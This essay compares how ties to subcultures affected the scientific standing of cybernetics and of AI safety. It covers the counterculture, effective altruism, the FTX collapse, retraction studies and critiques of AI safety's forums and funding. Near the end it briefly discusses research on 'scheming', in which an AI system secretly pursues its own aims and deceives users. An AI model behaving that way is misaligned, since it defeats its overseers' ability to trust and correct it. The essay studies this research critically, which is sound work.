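# Subculture Ties and Scientific Standing: AI Safety Compared with Cybernetics

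## Cybernetics, AI safety and the communities around them

Cybernetics is the study of feedback, control and communication in animals, machines and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948, and over the next twenty years its ideas spread into engineering, psychology, biology and management. In the United States it then lost most of its standing as a separate science. In the same decades some of its leading figures grew close to the counterculture, the American movement of the 1960s and 1970s around communes, psychedelic drugs, personal growth and distrust of official institutions.

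AI safety is research and policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. It developed alongside the effective altruism (EA) and rationalist communities. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and time do the most good. The rationalist community formed online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI risk.

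The histories of cybernetics and AI safety both raise the question of whether ties to subcultures damage a research field's credibility and, if so, with whom and how. Fields lose credibility for many reasons, and these ties may be the one that outsiders notice first.

### Cybernetics and its second order

Cybernetics grew out of a failed wartime project. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to track an enemy aircraft and forecast where it would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think about systems that act to reduce the difference between the present state of affairs and an intended one.

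A household thermostat is an example of negative feedback. In an essay for the catalogue of an exhibition called *Hippie Modernism*, Dubberly and Pangaro describe how a metal coil expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, and how its movement switches the furnace on and off. The furnace in turn changes the temperature, so the causation is circular.

Engineers had used feedback devices since the governors on nineteenth-century steam engines. In 1943, Wiener, Bigelow and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth made the new claim that one analysis of purposeful behaviour covered machines, animals and people. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson still remembered the excitement three decades later. In the published conversation *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Brand, Bateson and Mead, 1976), he called the idea "a solution to the problem of purpose" and said that natural selection, the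 body's internal regulation and a cat trying to catch a mouse shared the same formal relations.

From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held ten conferences in New York on these ideas. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and Wiener, Bateson, the mathematicians John von Neumann and Claude Shannon and the anthropologist Margaret Mead took part. After Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948, the meetings adopted its title at the suggestion of Heinz von Foerster, who edited their proceedings. The meetings were meant to develop a common language across the sciences. But Mead recalled that the mathematicians and physicists kept asking for longer runs of quantitative data, while she and Bateson wanted them to look at pattern. She said the psychologist Kurt Lewin went away believing that feedback meant telling a group afterwards what had happened. An essay in History of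 Anthropology Review proposes "misunderstanding" as the anthropologists' contribution.

USC's *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025) describes how the ideas still spread into sociology, ecology, economics and design, driven by the belief that one framework could explain a cell, a machine, a person or a city. In *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, Umpleby (2008) identifies roughly four groups whose work developed separately. The work of Alan Turing and von Neumann became computer science and artificial intelligence, and Wiener's became part of electrical engineering. McCulloch's became what is now called second-order cybernetics, while Bateson and Mead took theirs into anthropology, psychology and family therapy. Computing and control engineering did well. Any loss of standing mainly affected McCulloch's successors and the social scientists, who continued to call their subject cybernetics.

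Second-order cybernetics counts the observer as part of the system observed. Von Foerster, who opened and ran the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois (1958 to the mid-1970s), distinguished it from older cybernetics in 1974. According to Scott (2004) in *Second-order Cybernetics*, the older kind studied observed systems and the new kind would study observing systems. The standard example is a theory of the brain. It takes a brain to write one, so a complete theory would have to account for its own writing. The theorist is therefore part of the system being studied, unlike an engineer who designs a thermostat.

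Looking back in a Paris lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) acknowledged that science required the observer to stay out of the description, and that cyberneticians had entered "a forbidden land" by putting the observer in. This complicates the story of how the counterculture affected cybernetics' scientific standing, because a physicist could have thought less of the field for that alone, without knowing about its countercultural ties.

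Cybernetics did have social links to the counterculture. Stewart Brand, who interviewed Bateson and Mead in 1976, published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which Dubberly and Pangaro count among the icons of the counterculture. Bateson introduced Brand to von Foerster, and in 1975 Brand's foundation used proceeds from the catalogue to publish von Foerster's *The Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. Such connections are subculture ties, meaning members, money, venues and ideas that a research field shares with a community that has its own way of life or moral outlook.

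### Where AI safety got its people, money and meeting places

The AI safety communities formed before most of the field's university centres. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but he attracted readers with broader interests. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, describes rationalism as a community concerned with making good decisions and forming true beliefs. Its members met on the website LessWrong, their "de facto common room" according to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, where they wrote about decision theory and the philosophy of language. Some of the early bloggers, including Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser, went on to work on AI risk.

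Effective altruism has different origins. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is right to make larger sacrifices for people far away, since distance should not matter. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members give at least a tenth of their income.

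Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, connected effective altruism to AI safety. If humanity's future could be very long, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction looks like an excellent use of a donation, and advanced AI was one possible cause of extinction. Global catastrophic risk joined world poverty and factory farming as one of the movement's three main causes. By then, effective altruism and the rationalist community shared many members and ideas.

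Funding for AI safety followed a similar path. The investor Peter Thiel was an early donor who, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, appears to have last given in 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism (EA), made AI safety a focus area, and its giving rose considerably from about then. Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune to give away, was also a donor. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, funded EA and AI safety work before it went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

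A 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought AI safety wider notice, but much of the field's ordinary business stayed on LessWrong. From 2016, a yearly post there reviewed the literature on alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it is supposed to serve) and compared the charities working on it. In an older field, a literature review would normally appear in a journal and would not also serve as advice to donors.

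The same two years also brought the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and interest from the Obama administration. So AI safety gained standing while its largest tie to effective altruism was growing. This counts against a simple account in which such ties lower a field's standing, although AI safety started with almost none and might have gained more with different ties.

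### Standing, and who grants it

Scientific standing is the extent to which a given audience treats a field as real science. It can't be observed directly, but its visible signs are whether the field gets funding and university posts, whether journals publish its work, whether students and researchers join it, and whether outsiders cite it.

Cybernetics does badly on most of these measures. Umpleby reports that American universities set up a few programmes and usually closed them when the founders retired or died. Complex systems researchers at the Santa Fe Institute rarely refer to cybernetics, although their ideas overlap with it. The American Society for Cybernetics usually had fewer than 400 members. In *Pickering's Cybernetics* (2025), Pickering told a meeting of the Cybernetics Society that the field had become "a backwater".

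These signs do not necessarily show that outsiders rejected cybernetics. The American society fell to about a hundred members after 1987, when those present at a conference in St. Gallen decided to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics. Outsiders did not impose that decision. Missing citations do not prove contempt either, since Umpleby explains that without degree programmes to pass the ideas on, people kept reinventing the same ideas.

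The phrase "a given audience" matters because four groups judge a field, and they need not agree:

- fellow researchers, who review its papers and decide whom to hire;
- funders, both private donors and public agencies;
- officials and companies, who decide whether to act on its advice;
- the general public.

By the early 1960s, officials and AI researchers already had different attitudes to cybernetics, for reasons that had nothing to do with hippies. People who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to write useful programs had parted ways at the Dartmouth conference of 1956. After that, by Umpleby's account, cyberneticians and AI researchers had little to do with each other. Yet in 1964 a Washington luncheon club with members from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM founded the American Society for Cybernetics, partly out of fear that the Soviet Union was pulling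 ahead. A National Science Foundation grant then helped the society start a journal.

A similar split exists around AI safety in 2026. The Standard reports that many in the Trump administration believe effective altruism feeds exaggerated fears about AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views. The view count is little evidence that people believed him, but it shows that a message can reach the public even when officials dismiss it. Similarly, a scandal can make donors cautious without changing peer reviewers' judgments.

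### Shunning and discounting

A tie to a subculture can lower a field's standing in two ways. One is shunning, in which outsiders avoid the field because of who is associated with it, whatever they think of its work. A dean may find a group's papers sound and still decline to host it, for fear of how newspapers or trustees would react to its associates. The other is discounting, in which outsiders take the tie as evidence that the work is poor. A reviewer who learns that most of a field's members share a moral outlook may suspect that the outlook produced the findings.

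Reputational contagion occurs when people or groups who did nothing wrong lose standing because of their link to someone who did. For example, after a donor commits fraud, a university might refuse to be seen with his grantees, or a critic might argue that grantees who misjudged him have probably misjudged other things too.

Shunning and discounting call for different remedies. Distance from the subculture can end shunning, and a new name or funder may be enough. Distance does much less against discounting, because the doubt is about the research and only better evidence about the research will settle it. Discounting can be fair, because a tie to a subculture is evidence of poor work to the extent that poor fields have such ties more often than good ones do. If both have them equally often, learning of the tie should not change anyone's view of the work.

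Personal ties can also raise a scientist's standing, as the people around the Macy Foundation knew. Bateson recalled that a Macy meeting in 1942, before the cybernetics series, was titled "Cerebral Inhibition", which was "a respectable word for hypnosis". He also said that the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie had "respectable-ized" the hypnotist Milton Erickson by writing papers with him. Mead added that Kubie's colleagues would have struggled to cast Kubie out because he had once been a neurologist. Bateson and Mead were speaking more than thirty years later, as much for fun as for the record. Still, they describe scientists gaining standing from a respectable title and a respectable co-author, which suggests that personal ties can presumably lower standing too.

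Actual cases are harder to sort. Scott, who worked with the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, writes that he saw the field pushed to the margins, with critics calling its members "old fashioned and misguided". These complaints about the work might be honest scientific judgments, or the critics might have discounted the work because of a subculture tie without saying so. Membership can be just as unclear, and a tie that a person denies can still count against him if the audience believes in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of effective altruism, but The Standard places him close to it, noting that Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now married to his sister.

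### The comparison between the two fields

No published work seems to compare cybernetics and AI safety on their ties to subcultures. Writers who connect cybernetics with AI have mostly wanted to recover something from the older field. *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, looks to the Macy conferences for lessons in building a new field across disciplines. *#NewMacy 2021* (2021) proposes a new round of such meetings in response to "today's AI". Neither is concerned with how the counterculture affected the reputation of cybernetics.

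The comparison therefore has to draw on separate histories, many of them written by people with a stake. Umpleby took his doctorate at Illinois in the years of the BCL and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics, and Scott was a member of Pask's research team. The two fields also differ in a way that limits what can be concluded from either. Cybernetics had eminent members and a foundation's backing well before Brand met von Foerster, so one can at least ask what changed afterwards. AI safety has no comparable period before its ties, so the useful evidence comes from shocks such as the FTX collapse, when a long-standing tie suddenly became a liability.

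## The view that ties to a subculture cost a field its standing

The simplest account of how subculture ties damage a field is that outsiders judge its research by the people its researchers associate with. A university dean, for example, usually cannot tell whether a paper on controlling advanced AI systems is any good, but can much more easily find out who the author's friends and donors are. If those people come to look disreputable, the field suffers regardless of the quality of its work.

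No one seems to have directly measured whether ties to a subculture lowered the standing of cybernetics or AI safety. But scandals elsewhere in science come close to natural experiments, because the misconduct came to light on a known date and the existing work of uninvolved scientists did not change.

### From membership to a verdict

Hussinger and Pellens (2019) point out in *Guilt by association* that no scientist can personally verify every earlier result a new project depends on, so scientists rely on rules of thumb such as reputation. People further from the field have fewer clues, and one of them is membership of a community.

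Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, give a formula for this kind of reasoning. Their subject is the retraction, a journal's withdrawal of a paper it has published, and they assume that scientists are either reliable or unreliable. Suppose an observer thinks a scientist is reliable with probability *p*, and that unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the observer's probability should become

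*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + α(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 80% and α is 4, the new probability is 50%. If α is 1, retractions are equally common in both groups and the probability stays at 80%.

The same arithmetic applies when an observer learns that a field has close ties to hippies or to a disgraced donor. But observers have to guess α for such ties, and they may guess badly.

A scandal changes how outsiders judge a field even when its research stays the same. In October 2022, a dean might have taken a grant from Sam Bankman-Fried as a sign that a rich donor thought the work worth backing. After FTX went bankrupt a month later, the dean could have taken the same grant as a sign of poor judgement, although the papers it had paid for were the same.

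Researchers then react to the observers. Someone who thinks AI safety research is sound may still leave the label off a job application if the hiring committee might disagree, and a student can avoid the problem by choosing another thesis topic. Junior researchers have the most to fear. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger cite work by Jin and colleagues, who found that senior authors mostly escaped unharmed after a retraction, while their junior co-authors often suffered severely and sometimes lost their careers.

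This could make the original judgement come true. If the people with the best alternatives leave first, the field gets worse, and the observers who thought less of it because of its ties to the subculture will appear to have been right.

### Boundary-work

The observers described so far are honest but don't know the field's work. Scientists in neighbouring fields may know the work well and still have reasons to draw attention to a rival's ties to a subculture.

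Philosophers such as Karl Popper had long looked for a criterion that would separate science from everything else. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treated the separation as a practical problem for scientists and used the term boundary-work for how they draw the line. Drawing it helps them gain intellectual authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect research from political interference.

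Boundary-work means attributing selected characteristics to science, including its practitioners and values as well as its methods and knowledge. Critics can therefore place a field outside science because of who works in it and what they care about. A rival of Heinz von Foerster could attack his work without finding a mistake in it, by pointing out that the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog* was paying to print it. Scientists also have reason to keep their distance from a subculture with enemies in government, because they want to avoid political interference.

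But boundary-work also raises a problem for the view. A rival who wants a field's funding will use whatever argument is available. If the field had no embarrassing ties, he might criticize its mathematics instead. In that case the tie is a pretext, and the field would have lost standing without it. To show that ties themselves do damage, we need cases where only the ties changed.

### What a retraction does to neighbouring research

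In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted by 2009. For each one, they used keywords assigned by professional indexers to find earlier papers on closely related subjects, and dropped any that shared an author with the retracted paper. This left about 60,000 related papers. They compared citations to these with citations to the papers printed just before and after them in the same journal issues.

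After a retraction, citations to the neighbouring papers fell by 5.7% relative to the comparison papers, and the loss grew over the following years. Citations to the retracted papers fell by 69%.

New work declined more sharply. Areas where the retraction had left no findings to build on had an estimated 27% fewer new papers a year than comparison areas, and about 74% less funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These figures overlap because the funding measure only counts grants that led to a paper in the area within three years. The fall in papers was about the same in high-impact and low-impact journals, which is some evidence that the best people don't leave first, although a journal's impact is a crude measure of its authors' ability.

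When a retraction left findings worthless, neighbouring papers lost 7.8% of their citations if the retracted paper involved intentional deception, but none on average if it contained an honest mistake. If scientists were reacting only to the loss of a result, it is hard to see why intent should matter so much.

Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of stigma, but they acknowledge other explanations. One fraud may suggest that there are others in related work, or that the area is unproductive and cheating was the only way to get results there.

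To separate stigma from learning, they compared academic scientists with scientists at companies, mostly drug and biotechnology firms. Company scientists should care less about what their peers think and more about whether research can lead to a product. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers by about the same amount. Academics also cut their citations to neighbouring papers by 5.3%, while company scientists hardly cut theirs at all. If the neighbouring research had become less credible, company scientists should have cited it less too.

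Academics kept citing neighbouring papers that had contributed to a patent. Usefulness seems to protect research from stigma, even among people who care about their own standing.

Two well-known frauds show how hard it can be to tell, at the time, whether scientists are leaving a field because of stigma or because they have learned that the work is unsound. After Woo-Suk Hwang's claims about cloned human embryos were exposed as false, the South Korean government cut back investment in stem cell research for five years. Scientists elsewhere overreacted by abandoning his whole line of work, including some lesser claims that Harvard researchers later found useful. The physicist Jan-Hendrik Schön also faked results, at Bell Labs, but scientists who left that area were right to do so, since later research suggested that his materials could never have done what he claimed.

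These losses fall short of the collapse of a field. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that each area lost 75 citations on average, equivalent to removing one paper from the top 7%. The areas are also very narrow parts of biomedicine, so a researcher could leave one without changing profession. Cybernetics lost university programmes and most of its recruits, and a stigma of this size would explain only a small part of that.

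AI safety may be more exposed than the average suggests, because much of its research was recent when FTX failed. After a retraction, areas with a high share of recent papers lost 14.4% of their citations, while other areas lost 3.4%. Papers published more than three years before the retraction were relatively unaffected. The founding work of cybernetics, by contrast, was already a quarter of a century old by the time Stewart Brand was publishing von Foerster.

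### The offender's other work, and his collaborators

The neighbouring papers shared only a subject with the fraudulent work. Subculture ties connect people, so studies that follow people are a closer comparison.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger followed 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted, along with 759 similar scientists who had not. They counted only citations to work the scientists had published before the retraction and in a different subfield. Citations to this work fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group. The fall was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after honest mistakes.

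Eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones, but only in cases of misconduct. The formula above could justify this if misconduct were an especially good sign that someone had been unreliable all along. But the three economists found that misconduct was not relatively more common among scientists of low reputation, so it should not have been such a sign. One explanation they suggest is publicity, since frauds by famous people get far more attention than frauds by anyone else. That would matter for FTX, whose founder was one of the best known in finance.

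These scientists had coauthored a retracted paper. Hussinger and Pellens instead studied scientists who had earlier worked with someone guilty of misconduct but had no part in the case. They took their cases from the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded medical research. After the misconduct became public, other researchers cited these former collaborators 8–9% less than a control group.

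The collaborators could not have known what would come out later. Hussinger and Pellens call this stigma by mere association. In a 2017 Retraction Watch interview, *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?*, they said the result is causal if one accepts the assumptions of their statistical model. They compared these collaborators with those of equally eminent but honest researchers, so fame is less likely to explain the difference.

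Misconduct can seriously damage institutions too. At the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, two retractions for misconduct in 2014 led to a change of directors and a 40% budget cut, and half of the laboratories closed, merged or moved. Hussinger and Pellens also point out that contagion discourages whistleblowers, who can expect people to treat them as accomplices. A community that fears for its reputation therefore has a reason to keep quiet about warning signs, which may make the eventual scandal worse.

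### A donor's crime and a way of life

In almost all of these cases, someone had published results that were false or in doubt. Bankman-Fried defrauded the customers of a cryptocurrency exchange, which has no bearing on whether a result in AI safety is true, unless his money biased the research, which is a separate charge. The counterculture was not an offence against anyone. It is therefore unclear whether evidence about bad science tells us anything about either.

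In the retraction data, journals withdrew 202 papers for reasons that, like the FTX fraud, cast no doubt on research findings. These were mostly duplicate publication and plagiarism. Plagiarism is serious misconduct, but neighbours of these papers lost no citations. If people treated AI safety the same way, they would think no worse of its research because a donor had stolen from his customers.

Individual scientists do lose standing for misconduct unrelated to their results. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct*, a research summary, describes a study of 210 scientists at American research universities who faced public allegations between 1998 and 2019. Citations of their earlier articles then fell relative to those of other articles in the same journal issues. The accused scientists' closest co-authors cut their citations the most, and the effect was particularly strong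 among men.

Those close co-authors were among the people best able to judge the work, so they least needed other clues to its quality. Their reaction therefore looks more like shunning the accused than discounting the work. But the study measured what happened to the accused themselves, whose situation is very different from that of someone who took a grant from an accused person.

The nearest parallel to the counterculture case comes from Hollywood. Hussinger and Pellens cite Pontikes and colleagues' study of the Red Scare, when film studios refused to employ suspected communists. Actors who had merely been associated with someone on the blacklist were significantly less likely to get parts in feature films, for reasons unrelated to acting ability or fraud.

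This shows that a suspect allegiance can also harm the associates of those who hold it. But the studios had a blacklist to consult and reasons to fear ignoring it. A dean in 1970 who disliked a professor's hippie friends had nothing as definite to go on and much less to lose by doing nothing. The Hollywood result is therefore probably an upper limit on how much mere association with the counterculture could have harmed a scientist's career.

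Business scandals are closer to FTX. In a 2009 paper on how innocent organisations lose legitimacy, Jonsson, Fujiwara-Greve and Greve studied the scandal at the Swedish insurer Skandia, over which the chief executive and the board lost their jobs. According to INSEAD Knowledge, their work suggests that a scandal can harm the reputations of many other firms. Some investors who pulled out when the press coverage was at its worst may have missed above-average returns later, so pulling out was not obviously good judgement.

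A community built around a moral outlook provides similar evidence. *Organizational Wrongdoing as the “Foundational” Grand Challenge*, a review of research on misconduct in organisations, reports that sex scandals in the Catholic Church led to a sharp fall in membership. Some of those who left extended their distrust from one church to religion as a whole and gave it up altogether, while others joined more extreme congregations. A community can lose its moderates this way while keeping people who are more committed.

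Investors can also withdraw more easily than a professor can change fields. Donors and the public may therefore react to a scandal faster than researchers, and companies that find the research useful may hardly react.

If the pattern in these studies carries over to AI safety, people with personal ties to Bankman-Fried should have lost more standing than the field did. The damage should also have grown with time, since the penalty in both retraction studies was still increasing years later. A recovery within a year or two of FTX's collapse would therefore fit this view poorly.

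### The argument inside effective altruism

After FTX failed, one effective altruist argued that efforts to increase the number of people who identify as effective altruists might have done more harm than good. The movement's donors had generally assumed that this work was worth funding.

He thought FTX would probably not have existed without the movement's institutions. People had urged Bankman-Fried to work in finance rather than on animal welfare, he had then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and major effective altruist donors had initially funded his businesses. On this account, the movement may have helped cause about $8 billion in economic damage and possibly permanent damage to the reputation of effective altruism and longtermism.

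He put the chance that movement-building had been harmful overall at above 10%, said he was not certain even of that, and said that a public case against it would be valuable. He argued that FTX had revealed a kind of harm that people had left out of their calculations, and that there might be others, but he did not claim that the fraud alone outweighed the good the movement had done.

Other effective altruists disputed nearly every step. One thought the probability was below 10%. Another objected that most of the $8 billion had moved from some investors to others and so was not a loss to society. Someone replied that theft also destroys trust and disrupts people's plans. Another person asked why recruitment should be blamed when many other things had contributed, including the movement's habit of encouraging people to earn money to give it away.

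One reply supported him by recalling how people used to defend spending on recruitment. They had said Bankman-Fried was giving so much that finding even one more person like him would justify the whole cost. Now that his value was zero or negative, that argument was much weaker.

Much of this dispute is about harm that the movement did through FTX, which is separate from harm that its reputation did to AI safety. A movement might be partly responsible for a fraud without anyone thinking less of the research it had funded.

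Another participant made almost exactly this distinction, treating FTX as a reason to think worse of effective altruism's organisations but not to change one's mind about bed nets or AI. This reasoning seems right. But biomedical researchers could have made a similar distinction between a fraudulent scientist and his former collaborators, and they still cited the collaborators less.

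## The view that the ties distort the research itself

Some critics think that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and the rationalist community have helped cause faults in the research itself. If they are right, outsiders have good reason to discount the work. A university that keeps its distance because of Sam Bankman-Fried, by contrast, may be turning away good research.

### Two papers from outside the field

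*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, appeared in a 2024 special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. It examines how the AI safety community keeps itself going and produces what its members regard as knowledge. It covers four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

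They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research support each other. They imagined a computer science student who joins a campus society, reads its books and forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends her spare time on safety papers from the same forums. She meets much the same ideas at every step, and it becomes hard to separate the community's moral convictions from its factual claims.

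Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe the community. A study like theirs can show where researchers get their ideas and money, but not whether a particular finding is false. Physicists also recruit students, award prizes and teach newcomers what counts as a good result. The charge of distortion would look strong if outsiders tried to repeat the findings and failed, and weak if researchers with other funders and other values kept reaching the same findings.

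In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors used grants from FTX's Future Fund to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester, and thought of the money as just another grant. She thinks they should have asked what ideological project lay behind it. But professors who didn't know what their donor believed can hardly have bent their results to please him, though his beliefs could still have affected which professors got the grants.

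In the same issue, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much broader claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They studied the history of seven sets of ideas whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle almost any problem, and have roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

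Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their builders use the language of safety to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can write safety protocols for those.

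Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. Two of DeepMind's founders had a long history in these circles before they started the company, which is decent evidence of influence. It is harder to know whether other companies would have pursued AGI for profit anyway. If they would have, the ideas matter less than Torres believes.

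The claim about inherited prejudice needs different evidence, such as a comparison of AGI researchers' attitudes with those of other engineers. Torres also acknowledges that many people at these companies reject the ideas or don't know about them. In Asterisk, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. If one engineer at DeepMind believes in a posthuman future, another finds it ridiculous, and both do the same work, we can learn little about the work from the label.

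### Forums and funders in place of peer review

Critics inside the field have made more specific charges. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised the study of human extinction and global catastrophe, a field that overlaps heavily with AI safety. At the time, Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They published the paper in December 2021, almost a year before FTX failed, so their criticism was not made in hindsight.

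Cremer and Kemp listed where the money came from. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin supported its $25 million AI safety programme. Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, co-founded Kemp's centre. Open Philanthropy had given Cremer's institute over $14 million, and its grants for potential risks from AI came to $196 million by December 2021, though they note that not all of that concerned existential risk.

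Funding has remained concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of transformative AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

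Much of the field's work first appears on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, authors must win the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in alignment is not enough. A young researcher can therefore get training, a grant and an audience without having to persuade anyone outside the community.

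David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside academia why they don't publish in the usual academic venues. According to Transformer, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. Academics who study language processing see harm in this. They complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, keep reinventing existing methods.

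The defence of publishing without formal peer review is mainly about speed. The people who built the Alignment Forum said that twenty years earlier they might have started a journal, but a forum allowed faster and more comprehensive review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now release papers before review, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Peer review also fails in other fields, as the retracted biomedical papers showed.

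Speed is a good reason to post a result early, but it does not explain never submitting it to a journal afterwards. In *Against EA community received wisdom*, an effective altruist points out that many communities have tried to design the best institution for finding the truth together, and that peer review is the one that spread to nearly every discipline.

Some alignment researchers now agree that forums are not enough for reviewing research. *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, written by the founders of a new peer-reviewed journal, calls the feedback on preprints and forums "extremely uneven and illegible" and says that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review. *An Alignment Journal coming soon* describes their plans, which include paying reviewers and having them write a summary of each paper. Expert reviewers from within the field can check a proof or an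 experiment, but they are less likely to question an assumption they share with the author.

Much safety research goes through ordinary review, and many university students want to work on the subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, drew on an earlier collection of 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed. But they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, while AI ethics has had two large ones since 2018.

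The critics have also had trouble with peer review. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that its authors helped review each other's papers. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf said that many of the papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers thought they generalised too much about people. He regards this as pressure to avoid criticising the computing community. He may be right, but people on LessWrong who distrust mainstream reviewers could make a very similar complaint.

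### Values and the choice of questions

Cremer and Kemp think the field took its basic definitions from a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists value people becoming something beyond human, with much longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

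These beliefs affect what counts as a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who first formalised the idea of existential risk, counted permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By his definition, humanity would suffer one if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, just as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone. Few people would put those two futures in the same category. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

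Researchers' values may also affect what they recommend. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommends research into safe AGI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Delay might look like the obvious answer to someone who does not long for a technological utopia. Cremer and Kemp suspect that the recommendation reflects what the experts want, since the same field is more willing to stop dangerous research in biology.

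They don't claim that an unusual moral view is false because it is unusual, and they think many moral theories give us reason to prevent extinction. They propose studying the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future. This seems feasible for much of AI safety, because whether a model deceives its users does not depend on how much future people matter.

Researchers in every field choose some of their questions because of their values. Cancer researchers want to save lives, and that doesn't discredit their trials. The danger is that a shared outlook also affects how researchers interpret their results. One team has raised this concern about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Transformer reports that the team compared this research with studies of language in apes fifty years ago, when scientists fell into confirmation bias.

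Most of the papers that claim to find scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who expect very powerful AI soon. The team fears that such authors will see rogue intentions in ambiguous behaviour. The team takes the risk of scheming seriously and wants more careful experiments. One remedy would be to ask people with different expectations to judge the same model outputs without knowing what the experimenters hoped to find.

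The main reply is that safety researchers study far more than extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a systematic review, found work on a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system, and argues that this challenges the habit of equating the field with existential risk. But the review covers mainly peer-reviewed papers and calls for later studies to include forums. The community's outlook should be strongest on the forums, so a review that mostly leaves them out cannot settle whether the ties distort the research.

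Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study is a better test. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers with those of 1,770 papers from the two AI ethics conferences. This time they included work from the websites of 35 laboratories and institutes, several of them central to the community, but again left out blog posts. Both groups of researchers worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while the safety papers dealt more with risks from future capabilities.

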